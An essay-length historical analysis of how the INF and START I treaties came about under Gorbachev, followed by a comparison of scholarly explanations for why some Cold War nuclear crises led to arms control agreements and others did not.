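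Reagan's January speech did not bring the Soviets back to the talks. West Germany's foreign minister was reportedly so pleased with the text that he danced, but the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as propaganda. Moscow insisted that NATO remove the missiles before talks could resume. Andropov, who had been seriously ill during the exercise, died in February 1984, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also in poor health, so Reagan had no partner who could easily change Soviet policy. The two governments did agree in July to improve the hotline.

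The deadlock began to ease when Moscow proposed talks on space weapons in June 1984. On 22 November, about two weeks after Reagan's re-election, the two governments announced that Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, would meet in Geneva. They met on 7 and 8 January 1985. Gromyko told Shultz that the threat from SDI was "clear almost to the point of being primitive", and they agreed to negotiate on long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles and space weapons together.

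The new talks opened on 12 March 1985, more than fifteen months after the walkout. Moscow had dropped its main condition, since the Pershings were still in West Germany. Its wish to limit SDI explains this better than the war scare does, because it could restrain the American programme only through negotiations. Chernenko had died two days earlier, and Gorbachev had been general secretary for one day. His predecessors had therefore agreed to return to the table, but they had not accepted the terms that would later make a treaty possible.

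## Gorbachev and the treaties that cut nuclear arsenals

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. By the end of July 1991 he and two American presidents had signed two treaties, one to destroy a whole class of missiles and one to cut long-range warheads by about half. Most earlier agreements had only capped weapons or restricted testing. Gorbachev also let foreign inspectors onto Soviet territory, which Khrushchev had refused to do in 1963. Neither treaty came just after a superpower confrontation, but a reactor accident in 1986 may have made Moscow more open to inspection. A failed coup in 1991 led to further cuts.

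### New thinking and the scientists

"New thinking" was Gorbachev's doctrine that security in the nuclear age must be mutual and that no country can gain it by building weapons. Earlier Soviet leaders had been willing to sacrifice almost anything to match American forces. In a May 1986 speech to diplomats, quoted in Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Gorbachev called world war "the absolute evil" and said that nobody could win such a war or the arms race.

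Some Soviet officers had privately reached similar conclusions. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972. Soviet plans for a war in Europe assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that on a nuclear battlefield they could not advance even 50, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. The planners kept these findings to themselves because Party doctrine required victory.

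The political scientist Robert English emphasizes Soviet intellectuals who wanted their country to become part of the West, while Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* emphasizes the networks that Soviet scientists and doctors formed with Western colleagues. In the late 1960s American physicists had helped persuade Soviet ones that missile defences were futile. After Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, a new Committee of Soviet Scientists wrote to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds. According to von Hippel (2013), who then chaired the Federation of American Scientists, the federation replied that it had not, and he visited Moscow that November.

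The committee's chairman, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. His colleagues recommended cheap countermeasures against SDI instead of building a Soviet version. Soviet designers estimated that the countermeasures would cost a tenth as much as the American programme.

### From Geneva to the abolition plan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, because his administration wanted to test new warheads and argued that nobody could verify a moratorium. Gorbachev kept extending the Soviet moratorium until February 1987.

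Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Trump, Xi and Putin repeated in Shenzhen in 2026. One of Reagan's advisers saw this as a major reversal of Soviet policy, but according to Zubok the Politburo had agreed on the principle since the 1970s.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The United States and the Soviet Union would begin by halving their long-range forces and removing medium-range missiles from Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had overseen the plan, and his experts had a draft almost ready by mid-1985. Savranskaya and Blanton explain that the drafters expected Washington to refuse. If it accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev took the goal more seriously, and the plan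 made it harder for his generals to oppose deep cuts later. Many American officials called it propaganda, but Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down".

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The disaster showed how poorly the Soviet Union would cope with a nuclear attack, though it was not itself a nuclear crisis because no government feared that an attack was coming. In July Gorbachev complained to the Politburo that "nothing was ready", including civil defence and medical services, according to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986).

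Twenty years after the Chernobyl accident, Gorbachev (2006) wrote that it "opened my eyes like nothing else" to what a nuclear explosion might do. But he rejected the theory that the cost of the clean-up had forced him to end the arms race, and pointed out that he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident. His memories of Chernobyl are not wholly reliable. He denied that the Politburo had concealed anything, while the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) describes a cover-up.

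Soviet behaviour that autumn is better evidence that the Chernobyl accident had an effect. On 3 October an explosion north of Bermuda damaged a Soviet submarine carrying ballistic missiles. Moscow contacted Washington and issued a public statement, a response that the National Security Archive (2016) contrasts with the denials after Chernobyl.

### The first foreign monitors

Velikhov had begun looking for foreign monitors before Chernobyl. In October 1985 he suggested to von Hippel that a private group could check that the Soviet Union was not testing. In May 1986 he signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July to set up three stations around the main Soviet test site.

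Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake seismologists normally used. The signal from a distant earthquake is weaker at these frequencies, so a small explosion stands out. In 1979 a Norwegian array had detected a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan this way, from about 4,000 kilometres away, during a large earthquake near Alaska. In 1960 the American threshold for adequate monitoring had been about 20 kilotons.

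Many Politburo members disliked letting Americans in while the United States offered nothing in return. Velikhov told von Hippel that when Gorbachev asked him whether the project should go ahead, he answered that the Americans were "already here". But in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (1997), he said he had obtained permission from Gorbachev and Akhromeyev beforehand. Both accounts could be true if Gorbachev had approved the project privately and then met opposition from his colleagues.

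In September 1986 the Soviet government went further. At the European disarmament conference in Stockholm, it accepted on-site inspections of conventional military activities.

### Reykjavik and the package

Gorbachev and Reagan met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons and eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe, and he dropped his demand to count British and French forces. Reagan suggested eliminating all nuclear weapons by 1996, and Gorbachev agreed on condition that the United States confine SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

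Reagan blamed the failure to reach an agreement at the 1986 Reykjavik summit on the Soviet insistence on "a single package" meant to end the Strategic Defense Initiative, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Zubok thinks a proposal limited to medium-range missiles would have succeeded.

Gorbachev separated the issues four months later. In a memorandum on 25 February 1987, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Reagan had less than two years left in office and that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him. Yakovlev argued that an early treaty on medium-range missiles might make a larger one possible before Reagan left.

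The Politburo discussed the question the next day. In the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gromyko suggests taking the SS-20, the main Soviet medium-range missile, out of the package. Gorbachev hesitates because "we need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI". When the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, brings up the British and French missiles, Gorbachev answers that there will be no war with Britain or France. By the end of the meeting he has decided to "untie the package", partly to offset the bad publicity from the nuclear tests the Soviet Union resumed that day. He announced the decision on 28 February.

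Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev's fear of SDI had faded by then, partly because Velikhov and other scientists doubted it would work. The notes show that he still wanted to delay the programme but would no longer let it block every other agreement.

### The INF Treaty

In April 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz asked Gorbachev to include a new Soviet missile, the Oka, in the treaty, although Moscow had tested it to a range of only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Shultz warned that the United States would otherwise deploy similar missiles in Europe, and Gorbachev gave way. He kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting because the military strongly opposed the concession, which Sokolov called a "state crime". On 28 May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew across Soviet air defences and landed beside the Kremlin, which gave Gorbachev an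 excuse to replace Sokolov.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave the two countries three years to destroy them. The figures below come from the National Security Archive (2019).

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 |
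| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including 239 Okas. It eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991 (Harahan 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*). The treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads. An American official told senators that verifying their destruction would be too intrusive.

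By the end of March 1987, Moscow supported inspections at any time and place, which surprised American officials, who were not willing to go as far. The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites. It allowed each country 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, whereas Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three a year. Each country could also keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

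By 1987 Soviet missile forces were roughly equal to the American ones, so Moscow had less weakness to hide from inspectors than in Khrushchev's time. A complete ban was also easier to verify than a numerical limit, because finding a single missile after the deadline would prove a violation.

The two governments signed a smaller agreement on 15 September 1987 to open a nuclear risk reduction centre in each capital. The centres exchange routine notices, such as advance warning of missile tests, and leave the hotline free for the leaders. Once the INF Treaty took effect, they also handled its notifications.

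### START I and the withdrawals of 1991

Gorbachev hoped to sign START I in 1988, before Reagan left office, but the negotiations took until 31 July 1991. The two sides disagreed about how long to commit to staying in the ABM Treaty and about nuclear cruise missiles on ships, which Washington said inspectors could not tell from conventional ones. In July 1989 Velikhov arranged a test on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, where a helicopter carrying a neutron detector picked up a warhead on board from as far as 70 metres away. The governments still left these missiles out of the treaty, but each accepted a separate political limit of 880.

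Von Hippel describes START I's ceiling of 6,000 warheads as a cut of about half. The two governments again relied on inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that they had tried inspections on medium-range missiles before using them for long-range ones, where more was at stake.

Less than three weeks after the signing, hardliners in Moscow detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within three days, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and Washington worried about who would control the thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched battlefield weapons and remove tactical weapons from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October.

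Like the "mutual example" cuts of 1964, these withdrawals needed no treaty or Senate vote. They were much larger, probably covering more than 10,000 weapons, but neither country could inspect the other's withdrawals.

The withdrawals are this period's clearest case of a sudden danger producing quick action, since Bush acted about five weeks after the coup failed. But Gorbachev had already called for eliminating short-range weapons in 1987 and had raised naval arms control with Bush in 1989. According to a National Security Archive text reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2016), American officials admitted in Moscow that Bush's measures took up these earlier offers. The coup made Washington willing to take steps it had previously rejected.

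### Testing the explanations against the dates

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic decline strongly pushed Soviet leaders towards retreat. Soviet growth fell sharply from the mid-1970s, and over the decade before 1985 the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union spent 15 to 20 per cent of its output on defence, at least four times the American share. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made almost 8.7 million.

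If they are right, we would expect conservatives as well as reformers to have supported disarmament, and many conservatives did. Neither Gromyko nor Yegor Ligachev was a new thinker, yet they were the first to suggest separating the SS-20s at the February 1987 meeting. Gorbachev had probably settled the matter with colleagues beforehand. A week before Reykjavik, he had told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race because it was "already at the limit of our capabilities".

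Economic decline explains the terms of the INF Treaty less well. Scrapping newly built missiles cost money, and after Reykjavik, Gorbachev told his colleagues that "we should not touch our allocations for defense". He may have been reassuring the military, but Zubok dates serious budget pressure to the end of 1988, a year after the treaty.

English's *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence* criticizes Brooks and Wohlforth for neglecting the new thinkers' influence. If ideas mattered independently, Gorbachev should have made concessions that the economy did not require and that more traditional officials opposed. Giving up the Oka missile, accepting unequal cuts and admitting foreign seismologists all fit this prediction. Evangelista credits the international disarmament movement with the idea of the test moratorium and persuading Gorbachev to continue it after Reagan refused to join. But Akhromeyev's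 part in the abolition plan shows that some radical proposals came from officers with traditional aims.

American pressure best explains why medium-range missiles came first. Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple", and the treaty removed them on terms close to those Reagan had proposed in 1981. Pressure from SDI instead led Moscow to hold up every other agreement until February 1987. That month the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was urging Reagan to deploy the first defences as soon as possible, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987). Yet Yakovlev's main argument for a concession was that Reagan was politically weak. American pressure also cannot explain why Moscow offered more inspection than Washington wanted.

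Fear left over from 1983 is the explanation with the least support. If the alarm around Able Archer had changed Soviet policy, Moscow would probably have softened its position soon afterwards, but its negotiators stayed away from the missile talks throughout 1984. The notes of the February 1987 meeting do not mention the scare. Soviet leaders continued to fear the Pershings, but they would have done so without Able Archer.

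Chernobyl may help explain why the Soviet government became less secretive. Within six months of the accident, it had let in American seismologists, accepted inspections in Stockholm and spoken openly about the damaged submarine. Velikhov had suggested foreign monitoring before Chernobyl, so the accident probably made inspections easier to accept rather than giving Gorbachev the idea. Chernobyl cannot explain the test moratorium, the Geneva statement or the abolition plan, which all came before it.

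Suri (2024), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that a convincing account must include both leaders and wider economic and social forces. Economic decline would probably have led a more cautious Soviet leader to seek limits on the arms race too, but that leader could have asked for a freeze or equal cuts and spent years bargaining over inspections. Gorbachev's beliefs and advisers best explain how far the treaties went and how quickly he accepted their terms.

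### How long the treaties lasted

INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. From 2014 the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, an accusation Russia denied. American officials also objected that the treaty did not limit China. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after 31 years in force.

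START I took effect only in December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory. It expired in December 2009, and New START replaced it in February 2011. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House names the war and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it.

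Some of the physical results have outlasted the treaties. Between 1993 and 2013, American power stations used fuel made from the uranium in about 20,000 Soviet warheads. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, and the United States in September 1992. The world's stock of warheads fell greatly after the mid-1980s, but von Hippel and colleagues estimate that it has grown by a few hundred in the past three years because China is expanding its arsenal.

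## Why some crises led to agreements and others did not

Between 1962 and 1991, the time from a shock to a nuclear agreement ranged from about five weeks to more than four years. The table compares eight shocks. Some, such as the Chernobyl accident, were not nuclear crises, but they help show whether fear of nuclear war had a special effect. Scholars mostly explain the differences by what leaders learned or felt, what each government could check without exposing its own forces, or domestic politics.

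| Shock | Later agreement | Time to signature | Draft or terms ready? | Both sides frightened? | What closed the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, ended 28 October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 281 days | Yes, a Western draft | Yes | New leaders and the Vietnam War |
| China's first test, 16 October 1964 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 years 8 months | Only the main principles | Both worried, Moscow mainly about West Germany | Invasion of Czechoslovakia |
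| Invasion of Czechoslovakia, 20 August 1968 | SALT I | 3 years 9 months | No | No | The invasion itself delayed the talks |
| Sino-Soviet border fighting, from March 1969 | SALT I | 3 years 2 months | No | Only Moscow, about China | Disputes over trade and Africa, then Afghanistan |
| US nuclear alert, 25 October 1973 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 251 days | No | Soviet leaders more than American ones | No clear opening |
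| War scare, ended 11 November 1983 | INF Treaty | 4 years 1 month | Rival proposals | Some Soviet officers | No clear opening |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | INF Treaty | 1 year 7 months | Rival proposals | Only Moscow | Soviet collapse |
| Failed Moscow coup, 21 August 1991 | Withdrawals of short-range weapons | 37 days (to Bush's announcement) | Earlier Soviet offers | Washington, about control of Soviet weapons | Soviet collapse |

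In the two cases where a crisis plausibly helped produce a quick agreement, one side had already proposed the terms. Kennedy had offered the test ban in August 1962, and Gorbachev had proposed eliminating short-range weapons years before the coup. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty also came quickly, but mainly because Nixon and Brezhnev needed something to sign at a summit. Fear of war corresponds less closely to the outcomes than existing proposals do. Soviet leaders worried about war in 1973 but reached no important agreement as a result, while the United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I without a recent nuclear scare. An existing proposal was not enough to ensure a quick agreement either, since Khrushchev rejected the partial test ban for ten months before accepting it.

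### Counting the days

The Cuban Missile Crisis ended on 28 October 1962, and the three foreign ministers signed the test ban about nine months later, on 5 August 1963. Able Archer ended on 11 November 1983, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty about four years and one month later, on 8 December 1987.

An agreement within four years of a crisis is weak evidence that the crisis led to it. The American and Soviet governments signed nuclear agreements on at least eleven occasions in the 10,222 days between the test ban and START I. Even if crises had no effect, a crisis on a random day in that period would have had about a 28 per cent chance of being followed by an agreement within 281 days, and a 93 per cent chance within 1,488 days. These figures are only a rough guide, because agreements clustered in years of good relations.

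How quickly a crisis led to an agreement also depends on which agreement one counts. Able Archer ended 249 days before the two governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. By that measure, the 1983 war scare led to an agreement faster than the Cuban crisis led to the test ban.

A longer interval between a crisis and an agreement also leaves more time for other causes to contribute. Between Able Archer and the INF Treaty, the Soviet leadership changed twice, Soviet negotiators left the missile talks and came back, American voters re-elected Reagan, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. In the 281 days between the Cuban crisis and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the American, Soviet and British leaders stayed in power, and the main development was the worsening quarrel between Moscow and Beijing.

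### Nuclear learning

Nuclear learning occurs when experience changes what leaders or institutions believe about nuclear weapons. The political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) distinguished two kinds in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*. In simple learning, people use new information to change their methods but keep their goals. In complex learning, they realise that their goals conflict, and they change the goals or their order of importance.

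The hotline is an example of simple learning. Both governments still wanted to win the Cold War, but they had found that their messages travelled too slowly. Gorbachev's idea of mutual security looks more like complex learning, because it replaced his predecessors' goals. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, Khrushchev often presented peaceful coexistence as a way to defeat capitalism, and Brezhnev demanded security equal to that of the United States.

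Nye found that learning varied across five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces. Sometimes one side learned by watching the other. A Pentagon official told Nye that the US Air Force had decided it might be safe enough to keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons after seeing the Soviet Union do so.

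People in the same government can also reach opposite conclusions. Nye gives the example of two Soviet officers in 1965. General Talensky wrote that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than the idea that nuclear war could still serve politics. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin replied that officers who ruled out victory in advance would become passive and fatalistic. What the Soviet Union "learned" therefore depended partly on which officer its leaders listened to.

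In *Learning and foreign policy*, Levy (1994) described learning as a conceptual minefield. Governments often change policy without learning anything. A different policy may now serve the same interests because circumstances have changed, or new people with different beliefs may have taken office. The psychologist Philip Tetlock counted five uses of the word "learning" in research on foreign policy, some of them incompatible. One use counts any adjustment to new incentives as learning, which would include almost any change of policy. Levy also rejected the assumption that learning means becoming wiser, because leaders who draw the wrong lesson change their policies too.

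To show that a crisis taught a leader something, a historian needs to know what the same person believed before and after it, and have reason to think the crisis changed those beliefs. Khrushchev is a fairly good case because he was in power before and after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 he insisted on a suspension of underground tests, and by July 1963 he had dropped the demand. But his relations with China also collapsed in those months, so he may have changed his mind about his interests rather than about nuclear war. Gorbachev is a harder case. The Soviet leader's beliefs changed in 1985 because a new leader took office. Janice Gross Stein, in an article that Levy cites, called Gorbachev an "uncommitted thinker and motivated learner", meaning that he formed many of his views in office. If she is right, he did learn, but mostly from economic and political problems rather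 than from a nuclear crisis.

*Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994) proposes that leaders usually learn only from events with a large impact, such as major wars, and that they draw simple lessons about which policies work. The article tested this on small countries' choices of allies, so it may not apply to nuclear crises. If it does, it would help explain why the secret scare of 1983 had so little influence, and why Kennedy, Nixon and some Soviet officials all drew the simple lesson from Cuba that military strength had decided the outcome. An agreement requires the two sides to draw compatible lessons, and after Cuba some of their lessons supported an arms race.

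The lessons of a crisis also fade. Glaeser argues that people's understandings lose their force unless something renews them, so governments should study a crisis immediately afterwards, while the institutions that produced it still exist. This is consistent with what happened after the Cuban missile crisis, when the opening for arms control barely outlasted Kennedy's and Khrushchev's time in office.

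### Cohen's argument about fear

The political scientist Michael Cohen emphasizes leaders' feelings in *When Proliferation Causes Peace*. He argues that a country with new nuclear weapons often becomes dangerously bold, then more moderate as its leaders learn that nuclear threats are risky and achieve little. According to NIICE's review of the book, he attributes the early boldness to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. He argues that leaders begin to moderate when they experience fear of nuclear war.

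Cohen's article *Fear and Learning in Tehran* adds that fear makes people less willing to take risks if they also believe they have some control over its source. Khrushchev's situation in October 1962 fits this condition well, because he was afraid and could end the danger by withdrawing the missiles. He had threatened West Berlin repeatedly since 1958 but did not provoke another major confrontation there after the missile crisis.

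Cohen's other main case is Pakistan. Its president, Pervez Musharraf, may have adopted a more moderate policy towards India after a ten-month military crisis that ended in 2002. But Musharraf left office in 2008, and according to Perry World House, a conflict in May 2025 quickly led to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. If fear does make leaders more restrained, the effect may last only while those leaders are in office.

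Cohen's theory predicts that frightened leaders will avoid risky policies, but not that they will sign treaties. A leader can stop making threats and still refuse inspections, as Khrushchev did in March 1963. If fear had produced the test ban directly, the largest concessions should have come soon after the crisis, when the memory was freshest. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections in December 1962, but he made the decisive concession in July 1963.

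Fear is also hard to measure without inferring it from the cautious behaviour it is supposed to explain. A nuclear crisis can make leaders angry rather than afraid, and anger tends to make people underestimate risks and take more of them. In *The Missiles of 1962*, Katzenstein (2025) treats leaders' fear and calculation as only a first account of the Cuban crisis, and adds the failures of military organisations that the leaders did not fully control.

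### What nuclear threats taught China

China drew a very different lesson from nuclear danger. Its arms control tradition puts military capability ahead of reassuring its rivals, and it values secrecy. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this tradition one of the weaker side. Wu (2025) argues in *Keeping Pace with the Times* that scholars have wrongly treated a theory based on American and Soviet experience as universal.

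*Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025) traces China's lack of interest to a series of nuclear threats. The United States threatened China during the Korean War, and Chinese leaders decided in January 1955 to build their own nuclear weapons. The United States made further threats in two crises over Taiwan, and the Soviet Union made one in 1969. Washington and Moscow worried about surprise attack, the problem Schelling had described. China had a simpler fear, because for years it could not strike back at all, and a bomb would help with that in a way a hotline would not.

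The test ban confirmed Chinese suspicions, and Wu thinks Beijing came to see arms control as something the superpowers imposed on others once they had finished their own tests. When China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States had carried out 1,050.

Wu thinks China now needs to change its beliefs. Its stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and it is building 320 missile silos, so other governments have more reason to fear its intentions. But he does not expect Chinese strategists to accept that they share an interest in reducing risks until they are confident their forces could survive a first strike. He advises Washington to accept that each country is vulnerable to the other and to show restraint in missile defence. In *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Rust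 (2025) concludes that China's build-up may be creating an opportunity for talks.

This has some precedent, since Moscow rejected a missile freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1972, when it had nearly caught up. But the example also illustrates Levy's problem. If a stronger China agrees to measures it used to refuse, its leaders may have learned something, or they may simply have less to lose from the measures. So far the evidence of change is slight. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, the Chinese government repeated its old reasons for refusing reductions in its recent policy paper. In a speech before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi left out China's usual condition for negotiating, but that omission alone does not show that the policy has changed.

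### Inspections that expose too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons because inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where the base is weak and what else is there. This can prevent an agreement even if both rivals would be better off spending less on weapons and inspectors could prove that neither was cheating. An agreement therefore requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by exploiting what it has learned.

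Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that monitors it. The two can reach an agreement without inspectors if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much the new weapons would improve the cheater's position, λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and k is the cost of that round. The left side is the expected punishment. S is the combined loss that the two states avoid by having an agreement, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ makes the next round count for less than the present one.

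As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, λ 0.1, S 1, G 6 and k 0.04. The condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.50, so monitoring must catch at least 51 per cent of attempts. The two states therefore need inspectors if satellites catch only 30 per cent of attempts, but not if satellites catch 60 per cent.

The second requirement is that the monitoring state must not gain too much by exploiting what its inspectors see. Suppose that peace is worth 10 in total, and that an arms race would leave the monitoring state with 7 and the inspected state with 2. Let W be what the monitoring state could get by attacking or building more weapons using what its inspectors had seen. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 2.30. A deal must offer each state at least as much as its alternative, which is possible only if 1 + 0.9W + 2.30 ≤ 10, so W cannot exceed about 7.4.

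Suppose that each extra ten percentage points of detection raises W by 0.1, to the other state's disadvantage. Inspections that catch 60 per cent of attempts to cheat raise W from 7 to 7.3, and an agreement is possible. If each ten points raises W by 0.3 instead, W reaches its limit when detection is only about 45 per cent. Any inspection strict enough to deter cheating would be too dangerous to accept, so the two states cannot agree.

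The model implies that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the two governments could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and however little they trusted each other.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem outside the Cold War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how small its military stocks were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him.

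The model's main weakness is treating each state as a single actor. Satellites could monitor most of SALT II's limits, and both presidents signed it, but the Senate never voted on it. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are powerful only because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy them. That explains some of the opposition to SALT II, but many senators objected to Soviet conduct in Africa, which inspections could not have changed. Coe and Vaynman also assume that both sides want to save the cost of an arms race. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a question to settle before asking how to enforce an agreement.

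### Political upheaval as an opportunity

Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives domestic politics a larger role. She argues that arms control agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes its rival less sure what that country wants. She counted about 225 agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

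A government that is, for example, 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. If the rival then gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 50 per cent, an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with strict monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". When upheaval makes friendlier governments less sure of each other, they replace informal understandings with a written agreement and light monitoring, which she calls "hedging". A government doesn't need to know whether the new leader is better than the old one in either case.

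### The explanations tested against four dates

Coe and Vaynman's model explains the terms of the 1963 test ban very well, since the treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect without inspectors. American analysts thought in 1963 that Moscow objected to inspectors mainly because they might find targets for an attack. But this was equally true in August 1962, when Khrushchev rejected the same treaty, so the model does not explain the date. Fear, learning and the Soviet break with China may help explain it. Vaynman's theory explains the treaty poorly, because neither country had changed its leader since January 1961, and the two governments chose a treaty without inspections, whereas risking should have produced strict inspections.

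SALT I, signed in 1972, counts against the idea that leaders need a scare before they will agree to arms control. Coe and Vaynman compare it with the failed freeze proposal of 1964, which called for inspections, and argue that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded. But Glaeser notes that American satellites had given Washington a fairly realistic picture of Soviet forces since 1960. The Soviet missile force also caught up with the American one between the two negotiations, and one case cannot show whether parity or satellites mattered more.

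The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to agree on the purpose of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to conclude it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration's negotiation of the treaty served disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. An official could support the treaty for any of these reasons without having learned anything from a crisis.

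The 1973 alert is hard to reconcile with any theory that expects danger or upheaval to produce agreements. Based on Cohen's account, one could argue that too few of the right people were afraid, and that Brezhnev was angry as well as worried. Watergate had made American policy harder to predict, which on Vaynman's theory should have made Moscow more willing to risk an agreement, but Kissinger feared that Moscow would instead exploit Nixon's weakness. Coe and Vaynman's model explains little here, because the crisis raised no new limit to verify.

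Both theories about monitoring and uncertainty fit the 1987 missile treaty best. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials later realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories on those terms. In the second round, American experts designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. The treaty also limited inspections to listed sites, which protected other secrets.

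Vaynman describes a meeting in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987, where Reagan's advisers argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's political troubles at home. Each side was unsure about the other, and the two sides agreed on strict monitoring, as Vaynman's theory predicts.

The Soviet change of mind about inspections also shows how learning could enter Coe and Vaynman's model. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence more than real military strength. Inspectors would have seen much the same things in 1983 as in 1987, but Gorbachev thought they mattered less. The danger of an inspection is partly a matter of judgement, and a new leader or experience can change that judgement. The records offer little sign that the 1983 war scare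 changed the Soviet view.

### Few cases and overlapping causes

Eight cases are too few to tell this many explanations apart. In 1963, fear of war, the Soviet break with China, concern about fallout and an existing draft all favoured a treaty, and there is no way to test which of them were necessary. The cases are also not independent, because leaders in 1973 remembered the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and could use the hotline it had helped to create.

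The crises also differed in how dangerous they were. The cryptographer Martin Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of the total risk of nuclear deterrence failing in the 66 years after 1955, though it made up only 0.13 per cent of that period. If he is even roughly right, the Cold War provides only one example of how leaders behave after extreme nuclear danger, because its several other crises were much milder.

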